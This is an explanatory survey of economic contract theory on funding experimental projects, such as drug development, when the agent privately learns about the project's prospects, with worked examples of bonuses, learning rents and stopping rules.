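# Contracts for agents who privately learn whether a project can succeed

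## What is the problem, and when should a doubtful project be stopped?

Economists who study contracting for experimentation ask how to pay someone for work on a project that may turn out to be impossible. The topic belongs to contract theory, the branch of economics that studies how agreements can get people with different interests to cooperate. Li (2026), in *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings*, gives a typical case. A pharmaceutical firm hires a scientist to develop a drug, and at the outset neither knows whether such a drug can work. A successful trial would show both of them that it can. Until then, only the scientist sees the daily results, such as a promising test or a reading under the microscope, and only he can interpret them. If a year passes without a drug, the firm must decide whether to pay for a second year. Only the scientist could tell the firm whether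 that makes sense, but he has an interest in the answer because he would be the one paid.

Most drug projects fail. In *Need for NAMs*, Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026) collected the published figures since 1963 and found that some 80 to 91 per cent of candidates that entered clinical trials never reached the market. Biological causes, such as harm to patients or lack of benefit, accounted for 77 per cent of the failures. Several of these authors belong to organisations that oppose animal testing, and they use the figures to argue for replacing it, but the failure rates come from the peer-reviewed literature. The paper also cites estimates that failed candidates account for roughly three quarters of the industry's research costs, so firms' decisions about when to stop a project involve a lot of money.

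The same problem arises outside medicine. *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016) applies its model to farmers who try a new seed under contract to an agricultural company, and to authors who take an advance for a book that may not be feasible.

### The parties and the terms

Economists call the firm the principal and the scientist the agent. The principal ("she" by convention) pays for the work and wants the result, and the agent ("he") does the work.

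She cannot watch him work. In a period she pays for, he may work or shirk, where shirking means either idling or spending the research money on something else. Bergemann and Hege (2001), in *The Financing of Innovation*, model an entrepreneur who diverts an investor's funds, and note that a model of a researcher who saves himself effort would be equivalent. This kind of problem is called moral hazard. *Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström* (2016), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' survey of contract theory for that year's Nobel prize in economics, describes it as the danger that an agent whom nobody can observe does what is good for him but bad for the two parties taken together.

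An agent who had enough money and was not averse to risk could remove this danger by buying the project for a fixed sum. He would keep whatever it yields, so he would want to work exactly as long as the work is worthwhile. Few scientists can afford to buy a drug programme, so many models include limited liability, the rule that the agent never has to pay the principal. Bergemann and Hege impose this rule, and so does Li. Halac and colleagues leave it out of their main analysis to see what other frictions do without it.

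The models also differ in whether the principal can commit in advance to payments and a stopping date. She can in Li's model and in Halac and colleagues' model. In Bergemann and Hege's main model, the two sides make a new bargain every period, and the investor is free to fund another round if it looks profitable.

Rent is what the agent earns beyond the cost of his work because of something that only he knows or does. If a month of work costs him 0.10 and the contract brings him 0.13 on average, his rent is 0.03. We judge any contract against the first best, which is what the two parties would do if both could see all the work and knew everything either of them knows. Finding the first best only requires calculating when the work stops being worth its cost, because incentives play no role.

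### The exponential bandit

The standard model for that calculation comes from the mathematics of slot machines. In *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005) study players who each face a machine with two arms. The safe arm pays a known amount. The risky arm is either good, in which case it pays out at random moments, or bad, in which case it never pays. "Exponential" refers to the probability distribution of the waiting time before a good arm first pays. They used the model to study free-riding, which arises because players who can watch each other's machines would each prefer that the others did the testing. The model suits contracts equally well, and in a 2004 draft of the paper they credit Bergemann and Hege with having already applied it to one.

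Halac and colleagues recast the machine as a job. In each period, the agent either works, which corresponds to pulling the risky arm, or shirks, which corresponds to pulling the safe one. Working takes effort, which costs him c per period. The project is good with probability β and bad otherwise, and its quality never changes. If the agent works on a good project, he succeeds in that period with probability λ. If he shirks or the project is bad, he cannot succeed. (In Li's version, a bad project can also succeed, but with a lower probability.) A success is worth 1 to the principal, both parties see it, and it ends the project. Economists use "experimentation" to mean costly work of this kind, which may produce a success and is informative when it does not.

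The probability β is a belief, and it has to fall as failures accumulate. Odds show most easily by how much. The odds that the project is good are β/(1 − β), so a belief of 0.6 means odds of 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. Now let the agent work for one period and fail. A good project produces that failure with probability 1 − λ, a bad one with certainty. Bayes' rule, the rule of probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence, multiplies the old odds by the ratio of these two numbers:

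new odds = old odds × (1 − λ)

After n failures the odds are the original ones times (1 − λ)ⁿ. Written as a probability, the belief after one failure is

β(1 − λ) / (1 − βλ)

The denominator is the overall chance of failing in that period. Bergemann and Hege note that a failure changes the belief most when the parties are very uncertain, and hardly at all when they are nearly sure either way. The belief never reaches zero, since even a good project can have a long run of bad luck. The multiplication applies only to periods in which the agent worked, because shirking leaves the odds unchanged.

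### The efficient stopping rule

A period of work brings a success worth 1 with probability βλ and costs c. The efficient rule is to work as long as

βλ ≥ c

and to abandon the project for good once the belief has dropped below c/λ. Economists call the number of failed periods that this allows the stopping time. (Bergemann and Hege let a period cost cλ and a success pay R, so that λ cancels and their threshold is c/R.)

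The rule looks only one period ahead, so it places no value on the information that work produces. In Keller and colleagues' original game, that information is valuable because a player who learns that the risky arm is good can keep pulling it forever. Further testing can therefore be worthwhile even when the next pull is a losing bet by itself. Suppose a single player's safe arm pays 0.4 of what a good risky arm pays on average, and the player's discount rate equals the rate at which a good arm pays out. By the formula in their draft, the player should keep testing until their belief that the risky arm is good falls to 0.25, even though each pull below 0.4 loses money in the short run.

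In the contracting model a success ends the project, so the good news can't inform later work. A failure lowers the belief that the project can succeed, so if work is not worth its cost today, it will be even less worthwhile tomorrow. Halac and colleagues note that patience therefore does not affect the stopping time. The assumption that success ends the project is restrictive, because a firm that hopes one working drug will lead to several others has a reason to continue even when its belief falls below c/λ. Halac and colleagues say their analysis can be extended to cover such motives, but they judge that the extra insight would not justify the added complication.

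For example, suppose the prior, the belief before any work, is 0.6, with λ = 0.25 and c = 0.1. A success is worth 1 whenever it comes, because there is no discounting. The threshold c/λ is 0.4. Each failure multiplies the odds by 0.75, so they fall from 1.5 to 1.125, then to 0.844 and 0.633.

| Period | Belief before it | Expected value of the work (βλ) | Chance that the project gets this far | Addition to the surplus |
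|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.150 | 1.000 | 0.0500 |
| 2 | 0.529 | 0.132 | 0.850 | 0.0275 |
| 3 | 0.458 | 0.114 | 0.738 | 0.0106 |
| 4 | 0.388 | 0.097 | 0.653 | −0.0020 |

Each entry in the last column is the expected value of the period's work, net of its cost of 0.1, multiplied by the probability that the project has not yet succeeded. The entry turns negative in period 4, so the agent should stop after three failures. The first three entries add up to a surplus of 0.088, the most the two parties can expect to gain together. This equals the 0.347 probability that the project succeeds within three attempts minus the expected cost of 0.259, which is less than 0.3 because work stops after a success.

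The surplus of 0.088 is small for a project with a prize of 1, even with a generous prior of 0.6. The project in the example has a 35 per cent chance of success, compared with 9 to 20 per cent for the drug candidates in Filipova and colleagues' figures, but the prizes for those candidates were far larger relative to the cost of a month's work.

Under the efficient rule, the parties also abandon many good projects. A good project fails three times running with probability 0.75³, or 0.42, so in about a quarter of all cases they give up on something that would eventually have worked. When they stop, they still believe the project has a 39 per cent chance of being good. Stopping is still right, because a fourth attempt would cost 0.100 and return 0.097. Nobody can therefore judge a decision to stop by what a rival later achieves with the same idea.

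Halac and colleagues also give the stopping time as a formula. With β₀ for the prior, it is

1 + ln[ (c/(λ − c)) × ((1 − β₀)/β₀) ] / ln(1 − λ)

which comes to 3.8 in the example, and rounding down gives the three periods. Halving the cost of work to 0.05 would raise the number to seven, and raising the prior to 0.9 would raise it to ten. The effect of λ has no fixed direction, because a higher λ makes success likelier at any given belief but also makes every failure more discouraging, a point that becomes important when agents differ in ability.

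### What the agent may know and the principal may not

The principal needs to know β to apply the rule. As long as the agent does what she expects, she can calculate it without asking him, because both parties start from the same prior, know λ, and can count the periods without a success. After three failures, β is 0.388 and she closes the laboratory.

The principal's count is wrong if the agent did not work. Suppose that in the example he idles through period 1 while she assumes that he tried and failed. At the start of period 2, her belief is 0.529, but his is still 0.600 because he knows that nobody has tested the project. Private learning means that the agent comes to hold a belief about the project that the principal cannot observe. Bergemann and Hege note that the entrepreneur who controls where the money goes also controls how much anyone learns. The gap in beliefs can be worth money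 to the agent, in addition to the effort he has saved.

The agent may also have known something before he signed. Halac, Kartik and Liu's 2013 slides for *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation* use the example of Netflix hiring a firm to make its film recommendations 10 per cent more accurate. Neither side knows whether anyone can reach that target in the time available, but the firm knows better than Netflix how well suited it is to the task. In the model, the agent knows his own λ and the principal does not. Economists call this adverse selection, meaning that the agent has relevant knowledge, such as his ability, before the parties agree on a contract. His ability affects how the principal should interpret every failure, because an unsuccessful month by an able agent is stronger evidence against the project than one by a weak agent.

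The scientist has another advantage over the firm because he sees evidence along the way. He may make a finding, which is private evidence about the project's quality but not itself a success. In Li's model only a good project can produce a finding, so a scientist who makes one becomes certain at once that the project is good, while the firm sees only another month without a drug. Shirking can also make their beliefs differ, but a finding can do so even when the agent has worked exactly as agreed. The principal does not know whether or when the agent has made one.

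Real projects can contain all of these at once, but each model includes only some of them. Bergemann and Hege model hidden work alone, Halac and colleagues add hidden ability, and Li adds hidden findings instead. In each case the agent may want to appear to believe something he does not. Feigned pessimism means appearing less hopeful than he is, as when the scientist keeps a promising reading to himself or lets the firm count an idle month as a failed one. Feigned optimism is the opposite, as when he reports a finding he does not have or holds back bad results so that the firm will keep paying.

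## How does hidden work turn into hidden knowledge?

When a scientist developing a drug idles for a month and the firm counts it as a failed attempt, he saves himself the effort and also ends up knowing more than the firm. He has no extra evidence about the drug, but he knows the month's failure is not evidence against it, because he never made the attempt. Bergemann and Hege describe this as moral hazard over the agent's effort turning into adverse selection over his later beliefs.

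### How the two beliefs come apart

In the running example, an agent who idles through period 1 enters period 2 with a belief of 0.600, while the principal's belief is 0.529. If he works in period 2 and fails, his belief falls to 0.529 and hers to 0.458, so his still reflects one fewer failure than hers. Each further failure multiplies both sets of odds by 0.75. If he keeps working, his odds therefore stay a third higher than hers for as long as the project runs. If he idles a second time, his belief will reflect two fewer failures than hers.

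The principal cannot detect this from the results. Even an agent who works in period 1 fails with probability 0.85, so the principal expects to see no success most of the time.

The gap in beliefs is worth money to the agent because the principal has to offer a larger bonus when success is less likely. An agent with belief β who works for one period succeeds with probability βλ, so a bonus of c/(βλ) just covers his cost. A principal who can commit sets all the bonuses at the start, and she calculates the bonus for period 2 assuming that the project will have failed once by then. If the agent idled in period 1, the project has not yet failed, so it is more likely to succeed than she assumed and the bonus more than covers his cost.

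### What an idle period is worth to the agent

Under limited liability the principal cannot charge the agent anything, so she wants to keep the bonuses as small as possible. The smallest bonuses that could ever persuade him to work just cover his cost, and Li calls these myopic bonuses. In the example they are 0.667 in period 1, 0.756 in period 2 and 0.874 in period 3.

An agent who works throughout earns nothing from them beyond his costs. For an agent who has idled, the expected bonus from a period of work is

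c × (his belief / her belief)

because she divides by her own belief when she sets the bonus, and he multiplies by his when he values it. After one idle period the ratio is 0.600/0.529, or 1.133, so a period's work that costs him 0.100 brings in 0.113 on average. After two idle periods it is 0.600/0.458, or 1.311, and the work brings in 0.131.

The table gives the agent's expected gain, net of cost, from each plan that includes work in period 3, allowing for the chance that an earlier success has already ended the project.

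| Agent's plan | Gain in period 1 | Gain in period 2 | Gain in period 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work, work, work | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Work, idle, work | 0 | idle | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Idle, work, work | idle | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.027 |
| Idle, idle, work | idle | idle | 0.031 | 0.031 |

His best plan is to idle for two periods and make a single attempt in period 3, when the bonus is highest and his belief is still 0.600. The principal thinks she will get three attempts with a combined 35 per cent chance of success, but she gets one with a 15 per cent chance. Her expected profit is 0.019, not the full surplus of 0.088 she was counting on. The myopic bonuses therefore fail, although each one on its own pays the agent enough for that period's work.

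### The cheapest bonuses that keep him working

To find bonuses that do work, we start from the last period. An agent who idles in period 3 has no later bonus to collect, so a bonus of 0.874 is enough there.

In period 2, an agent who has worked so far holds a belief of 0.529. If he works, he has a 0.132 chance of earning the period-2 bonus, and if he fails, the expected bonus in period 3 will only cover his cost of working. If he idles, his belief stays at 0.529, and working in period 3 gives him a 0.132 chance of earning that period's bonus. Either way he makes one worthwhile attempt at a cost of 0.1, so he will work in period 2 only if the bonus is at least as high as in period 3. The same comparison shows that the bonus in period 1 must be at least as high as in period 2. The cheapest schedule without discounting is therefore a constant bonus of 0.874. Halac and colleagues also find a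 constant bonus when they add limited liability to their model.

With a constant bonus, the agent can no longer gain by waiting for a better price. All that matters to him is how many attempts he makes. One attempt is worth 0.031 to him, two are worth 0.044, and three are also worth 0.044 because the third exactly covers its cost. (Economists assume that an agent who is indifferent does what the principal asks. She could settle the matter by adding a trifle to the bonus.)

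Discounting makes the principal's task a little easier, since an agent who puts off his attempt also has to wait for his money. Write δ for the discount factor, the value today of 1 received a period later. Li gives the rule for this case, in a version of his model where both parties see any findings:

bonus now = (1 − δ) × myopic bonus now + δ × next period's bonus

With δ = 0.9, the three bonuses would be 0.843, 0.862 and 0.874, rising over time but much more slowly than the myopic ones. If δ is 1, the first term disappears and the bonus is constant. Halac and colleagues' contract for the weaker of two types of agent follows the same rule.

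The constant bonus of 0.874 gives the agent a rent of 0.044, half the project's surplus. He earns 0.031 of it in period 1, when his chance of success is highest, and 0.013 in period 2. If he had 0.044 in cash, the principal could charge him that much at the outset and take back the whole rent. Private learning therefore costs her money only when the agent also has limited liability.

### Why the principal stops too early

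The principal also chooses how long the project runs, and the bonus depends on that choice. In a two-period project, the last myopic bonus is 0.756, so she pays that amount in both periods. In a one-period project, she pays 0.667.

| Periods of work | Bonus | Chance of success | Surplus | Agent's rent | Principal's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.150 | 0.0500 | 0 | 0.0500 |
| 2 | 0.756 | 0.263 | 0.0775 | 0.0133 | 0.0642 |
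| 3 | 0.874 | 0.347 | 0.0881 | 0.0444 | 0.0437 |

The principal stops after two periods, although three would be efficient, because the third would add 0.011 to the surplus but 0.031 to the agent's rent. All of that extra rent comes from periods 1 and 2, in which she would have to raise the bonus from 0.756 to 0.874 to stop him from waiting. The bonus in period 3 would only cover his cost.

The chance that the project succeeds falls from 35 to 26 per cent. The principal closes it when the believed chance that it can succeed is 0.458, even though another attempt would cost 0.100 and return an expected 0.114.

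A little algebra shows how large the effect is for other numbers. With a constant bonus and no discounting, asking for one more period after n failures pays the principal only if a success is worth at least

(c/λ) × [1 + (1 − β₀) / (β₀(1 − λ)²ⁿ)]

The efficient rule has the same formula with n in place of 2n, so she acts as if each failure counted twice and asks for roughly half the efficient number of periods. For instance, she would stop after four periods instead of seven if the cost of work were 0.05, and after five instead of ten if the prior were 0.9 and the cost were at its original value.

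The halving is specific to this simple case, but the error goes in the same direction more generally. Li proves, again for findings that both parties can see, that the principal never lets an agent without a finding work longer than is efficient and may stop him sooner, because the rent grows with the length of the project. Halac and colleagues add that, under limited liability, she would not extend work past the efficient date because the last bonus would have to be larger than the success is worth to her, and she could not recover the difference through a fee. In the example, a fourth period would need a bonus of 1.03 for a success worth 1.

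A project can end early even when no one is learning in private. In *Optimal Project Management* (Bonatti, Cetemen and Toikka, 2026), the agent's effort is hidden but everyone can see the project's progress, so the principal and the agent can't come to hold different beliefs. The principal also abandons the project too readily in this case, because hidden effort from an agent who dislikes risk costs her more than effort she could observe.

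### Two temptations that are easy to confuse

The agent may put off success for two reasons, only one of which involves learning. The other is that success ends the project, along with whatever the agent expected to earn from later periods. Halac and colleagues call this a dynamic agency effect. A larger bonus tomorrow gives the agent more reason to keep the project going until then, which weakens the incentive to work today.

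This effect can arise even when there is nothing to learn. Bergemann and Hege show it with a project that both sides know to be good. Their entrepreneur, unlike the agent in the example, can pocket the research money. With the example's numbers, such a project has λ = 0.25, funds of 0.1 per period and two periods to go. In the last period the entrepreneur invests only if the bonus is at least 0.4, because a 0.25 chance of earning 0.4 is worth the 0.1 he could pocket. He therefore expects to earn 0.1 in that period whether he invests the money or pockets it. A success in the first period would deprive him of this 0.1, so the first-period bonus has to be 0.5. Both parties remain certain that the project is good, even after an idle period.

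The other temptation is to stay hopeful. Idling spares the agent a failure that would have lowered his own belief, and the remaining bonuses are worth more to him at the higher belief. The part of the rent that offsets this gain is the learning rent. (Bergemann and Hege treat it as one of three parts of what their entrepreneur must receive.)

Both temptations are present in the running example, but one is much larger than the other. To keep the agent working in period 1 of a three-period project, the principal has to give him an expected bonus of 0.131. Of this, 0.100 covers the cost of his work. Another 0.002 compensates him for the 0.15 probability that he succeeds and loses a future rent of 0.016. The remaining 0.029 is learning rent, the difference between what the last two periods are worth to an agent who has idled (0.044) and to one who has worked and failed (0.016). In period 2, the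 learning rent is 0.016 and there is no future rent to lose.

Even the 0.002 would vanish if the parties knew from the start that the project was good. The agent in the example supplies his own effort and gets no money from an idle period. A bonus of 0.4 would compensate him for his effort in every period, he would have no future rent to protect, and the principal could let him work until he succeeded. In Bergemann and Hege's model, some rent would remain because the entrepreneur can always keep the funds for himself. So what the agent gets from an idle period determines whether uncertainty about the project causes the problem or only makes it worse.

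### When output varies by degrees

In the models so far, a period brings either a success or nothing. In a second family of models, the principal sees a continuous measure of performance, such as a cash flow, and shirking distorts her inference more directly. DeMarzo and Sannikov, in *Learning, Termination, and Payout Policy in Dynamic Incentive Contracts*, study a project whose future profitability both sides estimate from its output. Shirking reduces output and so lowers the principal's estimate, and the agent earns a rent from the gap between her estimate and his own. He, Wei and colleagues, in *Optimal Long-Term Contracting with Learning*, model output as the sum of effort, unknown profitability and noise. Suppose the principal expects 60 in a month, of which 10 should come from effort, and the agent idles and delivers 50. If she attributes half the shortfall to poor profitability, she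 will expect only 55 the next month. He then works normally, delivers 60 and collects a reward for beating her expectations. Because effort and profitability add up, effort is equally productive in a good project and a bad one. The idle agent therefore gains from her low expectations, whereas in the success-or-nothing models he gains because his effort is likelier to succeed than she thinks. Late incentives are costly for a similar reason in both kinds of model. He, Wei and colleagues find that high-powered pay later on makes shirking more tempting in every earlier period, so their principal asks for more effort at the beginning.

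In *Dynamic contracts when the agent's quality is unknown*, Prat and Jovanovic (2014) assume that the agent's quality never changes, so each new result moves the principal's estimate less than the one before. The agent can therefore mislead her most at the start, and she can tie his pay less closely to performance as the relationship goes on. They also explain why uncertainty about quality can instead encourage effort in an ordinary job market. Future employers pay for talent, so an employee has a reason to work hard to avoid appearing worse than he is. A principal who has committed to a long contract pays for effort instead, so the agent benefits if she expects little of him.

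### Nobody is deceived

All of these deceptions are hypothetical. When both parties do what the contract leads them to do, which economists call being "on the path of play", the agent works in every period the principal asks for. She knows that he does, because she has set the bonuses so that he has no reason to idle, and their beliefs therefore fall together. The same is true in a model that He and colleagues describe, where the agent knows more than the principal only if he has departed from the plan. The principal pays the learning rent to prevent a gap between their beliefs.

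Stopping after two periods also looks odd once the contract is under way, because after two failures both parties agree that a third attempt is worth making. The principal could offer a new bonus of 0.874 for that attempt alone and expect to gain 0.014. But if the agent foresees this offer, he will not work in the first two periods for a bonus of 0.756. Working as asked would earn him 0.013, while idling twice and then making his one attempt at the higher bonus would earn him 0.031. The two-period contract therefore gets him to work only if he is sure that the principal will refuse a third period, even though both would want to continue by then.

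## What happens when the funder cannot commit to a stopping date?

If the principal in the running example cannot bind herself to stop after two periods, she has to offer the three-period bonus of 0.874 from the start, which lowers her expected profit from 0.064 to 0.044. However, the project then runs for the efficient three periods, so no surplus is wasted in this example.

Bergemann and Hege reach a more pessimistic result because their agent handles the research money himself. In their model, funding ends too early even though no one can commit to ending it.

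### An entrepreneur who asks for money every period

An entrepreneur has an idea but no wealth. Each period he asks an investor for cλ and offers her a share of R, the prize for success. If she accepts, he either invests the money or diverts it to himself. Invested money brings success with probability λ if the project is good. The agreement covers only that period, and if she refuses, he can make a new offer in the next. Investors compete for projects, so she accepts terms that just let her break even, and he keeps the rest.

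Suppose the investor provides an amount c when the believed probability that the project can succeed is β. The expected return is βR, so the project is worth funding until β falls to c/R. But the investor has to get c back on average, and the entrepreneur also has to expect at least c, or he would pocket the money instead. Funding therefore ends once βR falls below 2c, at a belief of 2c/R, even though each dollar invested at that point still returns two dollars on average.

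The project in the running example could not begin on these terms. A period costs 0.1 and λ is 0.25, so Bergemann and Hege's c would be 0.4 and funding would end at a belief of 0.8, which is above the project's starting belief of 0.6.

Suppose a richer project has c = 1 and R = 5, so that stopping is efficient at a belief of 0.2 but funding ends at 0.4. Bergemann and Hege let the periods become very short, which turns λ and the discount rate r into rates per year, here 0.5 and 0.1. If the project starts at a belief of 0.6 and is good, it has a 44 per cent chance of running out of funding before it succeeds, compared with 17 per cent under the efficient rule.

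### The three payments that keep him honest

The break-even condition of 2c covers only the last round of funding. Earlier on, the entrepreneur also has a future to protect. Write V for his stake, meaning everything he expects to gain from the project from now on. When the investor cannot see what he does with the money, his expected reward for investing it has to cover three things:

- the money he could pocket today, c;
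- the future funding that a success would end, βV;
- the learning rent, (1 − β)V.

These amounts are per c of funding, paid out in small instalments. The second payment is his stake multiplied by the rate at which investment brings success and so ends the project. The third arises because, after a diversion, the investor judges his later proposals using her lower belief, while he values his share using his higher one. The gap between the two beliefs grows fastest, relative to the belief itself, when β is low, so the learning rent has the factor 1 − β.

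In the example, the entrepreneur's stake is 2.5 at a belief of 0.9. For each 1 of funding he needs 3.5, made up of 1 for the money itself, 2.25 for the funding he might lose and 0.25 in learning rent. The project returns 4.5 on average and the investor takes 1, which leaves exactly the 3.5 he needs.

If the investor funded the project at full speed until the belief reached 0.4, the agent's stake at a belief of 0.9 would be 2.67, less than the 3.67 he would need to stay honest. More generous funding later makes him less willing to risk a success now, because success would end the funding. The investor therefore accepts his proposals only some of the time, which amounts to a slower flow of money when periods are very short. She is willing to refuse a round because she only breaks even on each one and so loses nothing. The delay lowers the agent's stake because he discounts money that comes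 later.

Patience makes cooperation harder here because a patient entrepreneur is more willing to wait and try later. This reverses the familiar result that patient people cooperate more easily in repeated dealings because they care about the future. If the discount rate in the example were 0.2, the investor could fund the project at full speed throughout.

### When the investor can see the money

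Bergemann and Hege also consider an investor who can watch where the money goes. They call this relationship financing, because she has to stay close to the project, and they call the case where she cannot see how the money is used arm's-length financing. In relationship financing she sees any diversion but cannot prove it in court, so no contract can punish it. She and the entrepreneur always hold the same belief about the project, so the learning rent disappears.

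But the funder also knows, after a diversion, that the project is as promising as it was before. If it was worth funding then, she has no reason to turn the entrepreneur down when he returns with the same proposal. At full speed he could pocket 0.5 a year forever, which at a discount rate of 0.1 is worth 5 today, as much as the prize. The project could never pay him that much for being honest, because even if both were certain that it was good, it would be worth only 3.33 after repaying her costs.

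The investor can respond only by slowing the funding. If the entrepreneur invests the money and fails, the shared belief falls and later funding slows, so he loses something by investing even when he does not succeed. Funding becomes very slow as the belief approaches 2c/R. In the limit of very short periods, the belief keeps approaching 2c/R but never reaches it.

At arm's length, the investor cannot be drawn into this endless restart. If the entrepreneur diverts a round of money, she believes that he invested it and failed, so her belief that the project can succeed falls just as it would have if he had. After a finite number of rounds, her belief reaches 2c/R, and she refuses further funding because she expects another round to lose money, even though she never promised to stop. Her inability to see the diversion therefore has the same effect as a commitment to stop, at the cost of the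 learning rent.

This argument assumes that the investor can commit to staying ignorant. If she could look into the accounts whenever she liked, she would be tempted to do so just before refusing the last round. Bergemann and Hege admit that their model does not explain where this commitment comes from. They suggest that an investor may lack the expertise or staff to monitor a project and could not acquire them quickly.

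### Does funding speed up or slow down?

The answer depends on two comparisons. The first is between the prize, R, and 2c + cλ/r. When both parties are nearly certain that the project is good, R has to cover this sum, which consists of the investor's cost, the money the entrepreneur could pocket today and the value of pocketing it forever. If it does, the investor can fund a very promising project at full speed under either arrangement.

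The second comparison, between R and 4c, matters only for arm's-length funding. R is above 4c exactly when the belief at which funding ends, 2c/R, is below one half. In that case, as we move back in time from the end of the project, the amount available to pay the entrepreneur grows faster than his stake, so full funding is possible in the final phase. If R is below 4c, his stake grows faster, and the investor has to slow the funding as the end approaches.

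| Size of the prize | Investor sees the use of the money | Investor does not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4c and below 2c + cλ/r | Never at full speed, and slowing | Never at full speed, and slowing |
| Below 4c, but at least 2c + cλ/r | Full speed at first, then slowing | Full speed at first, then slowing |
| Above 4c, but below 2c + cλ/r | Never at full speed, and slowing | Slow at first, then full speed to the end |
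| Above 4c and at least 2c + cλ/r | Full speed at first, then slowing | Full speed throughout |

In the example, 4c is 4 and 2c + cλ/r is 7, so a prize of 5 falls in the third row. When the constraint binds at arm's length, the investor funds the project at the fraction

(r/λ) × (βR − 2c) / ((2β − 1)c)

of full speed. The next table compares this with the other arrangement and with the efficient rule.

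| Belief | Arm's length | Relationship | Efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.625 | 0.40 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.26 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.07 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.02 | 1 |
| 0.4 | ends | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | – | – | ends |

The arm's-length formula gives a funding rate of 1 at a belief of 0.6, which Bergemann and Hege give as the point where full funding begins. Their equations for the entrepreneur's stake seem to put that point earlier. If the investor funds at full speed from 0.6 to the end, the entrepreneur's stake at 0.6 is 0.94, but the project can support a stake of 1. This gap closes only at a belief of about 0.73, so on this calculation the funding rate jumps there from 0.72 to 1 instead of climbing smoothly to 1 at 0.6. The direction of change and the end point are the same either way.

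Oddly, the investor holds back while she is optimistic and pays freely once she has become doubtful. She can be generous late in the project because the entrepreneur has little remaining funding to protect.

### Is it always better not to look?

In the example, the arm's-length investor funds the project faster at every belief until the end. Bergemann and Hege prove in the 2001 discussion paper that she never funds it more slowly, whatever numbers are used. Since the investor breaks even in both cases, the whole gain goes to the entrepreneur. At a belief of 0.9, the project is worth 2.50 to him at arm's length and 1.98 under relationship financing, compared with 2.70 under the efficient rule. Bergemann and Hege call the result surprising because the arrangement with less information does better.

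The proof depends on the project having no outside deadline. Under relationship financing, the damage arises because the entrepreneur can keep starting again indefinitely. Bergemann and Hege note that a deadline would weaken the advantage of arm's-length funding, and that if the deadline were short enough, the learning rent would outweigh that advantage.

The claim that not looking is always better is best treated as a result of the 2001 version, because Bergemann and Hege no longer claim a general ranking in the abstracts of their 2004 revision and 2005 article. In both abstracts, they describe a trade-off between the lack of commitment in relationship financing and the information rents at arm's length. They still find that funding stops too early under both kinds of financing, and that money becomes tighter over time under relationship financing and looser at arm's length.

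### Threats that nobody would carry out

The investor's weakness under relationship financing rests on the assumption that both parties' behaviour depends only on the current belief. Game theorists call an equilibrium with this property Markov. (In an equilibrium, neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour.) But the investor sees every diversion, so perhaps the two could agree that she will fund the project at full speed until he diverts money, and slowly ever after.

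Bergemann and Hege test this idea on a project that both parties know to be good. With the example's numbers, the funder finances the project at 0.6 of full speed in the Markov equilibrium, and the entrepreneur's stake is 3. If he always invested and she always paid, his stake would be 3.33. The threat of returning to the Markov equilibrium, where his stake is only 3, is enough to deter him from diverting money, so full funding is also an equilibrium.

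After a diversion, the project is as good as before, and the entrepreneur would gain 0.33 if the parties ignored the diversion and returned to full funding. The investor breaks even either way, so she would have no reason to object. Foreseeing this, the entrepreneur would not take the threat seriously. Bergemann and Hege therefore require an equilibrium to be renegotiation-proof, which means that the parties can never make one of them better off and neither worse off by acting as they would have at the same belief after a different history. They prove that only the Markov equilibrium meets this requirement under relationship financing. They don't need the requirement under arm's-length financing, because the investor's falling belief means the project has a last round, and reasoning backward from that round leaves only one equilibrium.

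A long-term contract can help even when the investor cannot credibly threaten to stop funding. If the project earns more than both sides need in some periods, the investor can keep the excess in return for accepting losses in others. Under relationship financing the excess comes early, so she profits first and subsidises the project later. The contract helps only if the initial belief in the project is high enough for full funding. At arm's length, if R exceeds both 4c and 2c + cλ/r, such a contract lets her fund the project at full speed from the start and continue after the belief falls below 2c/R. Bergemann and Hege allow the parties to renegotiate these contracts, which limits how the parties can arrange the subsidies.

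Bergemann and Hege (1997), in *Venture Capital Financing, Moral Hazard and Learning*, had earlier studied the same problem without renegotiation. In that model the investor can commit to a whole schedule of shares, but she still may not be able to fund the project for as long as is efficient. Over the whole contract, the entrepreneur must expect to receive the discounted sum of each period's funds, multiplied by the ratio of the starting belief to the belief in that period, so funds provided after the belief has halved count double. A larger prize lengthens both the funding and the efficient search, but the funding may still end too early however large the prize is.

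The 1997 paper also considers two ways of reducing the entrepreneur's rent. If the investor can pay to monitor him in some periods, she should do so towards the end. Late monitoring has a lower expected cost, because the project may succeed before then, and it removes a reason to wait in every earlier period. She can also replace him with a series of managers who each stay for one period and so gain nothing by waiting. This is worthwhile if a contract with the entrepreneur alone would end before the belief reached 2c/R.

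### When the funder makes the offers

In these results, the entrepreneur proposes the terms and collects any surplus. Bergemann and Hege briefly consider having the investor propose them instead. They expect no change in the pace of funding if R is below 4c. If R is above 4c, they expect faster funding at arm's length, because the entrepreneur has less to gain by waiting when profits go to the investor.

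Hörner and Samuelson (2013), in *Incentives for experimenting agents*, build their model around the principal's offers. The principal pays for the experiments but cannot see the agent's actions or commit to anything in the future. In the working paper of the same title, they explain that she may delay funding on purpose, because an agent who expects less from the future costs less to motivate today.

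But they also find equilibria outside the Markov class that are better for the principal and may be better for both parties. The efficient ones begin with as much experimentation as possible, then switch to the worst continuation that is itself an equilibrium. The early work is done while the belief is still high, when it is most valuable. Because the agent expects little afterwards, he has little to lose by succeeding. In Bergemann and Hege's example, the entrepreneur needed 3.5 for each 1 of funding at a belief of 0.9, and 2.5 of that made up for the future payoff he would lose by succeeding. If he expected nothing afterwards, 1 would be enough.

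The switch serves much the same purpose as a stopping date, but no contract enforces it, so it works only if both parties expect it and act on that expectation. A principal and an agent who are on good terms, and who both see a project still worth pursuing, seem unlikely to settle for the worst way of continuing it. Hörner and Samuelson's result therefore shows what the parties could achieve if they coordinated on the switch, which they might not do because of the renegotiation problem.

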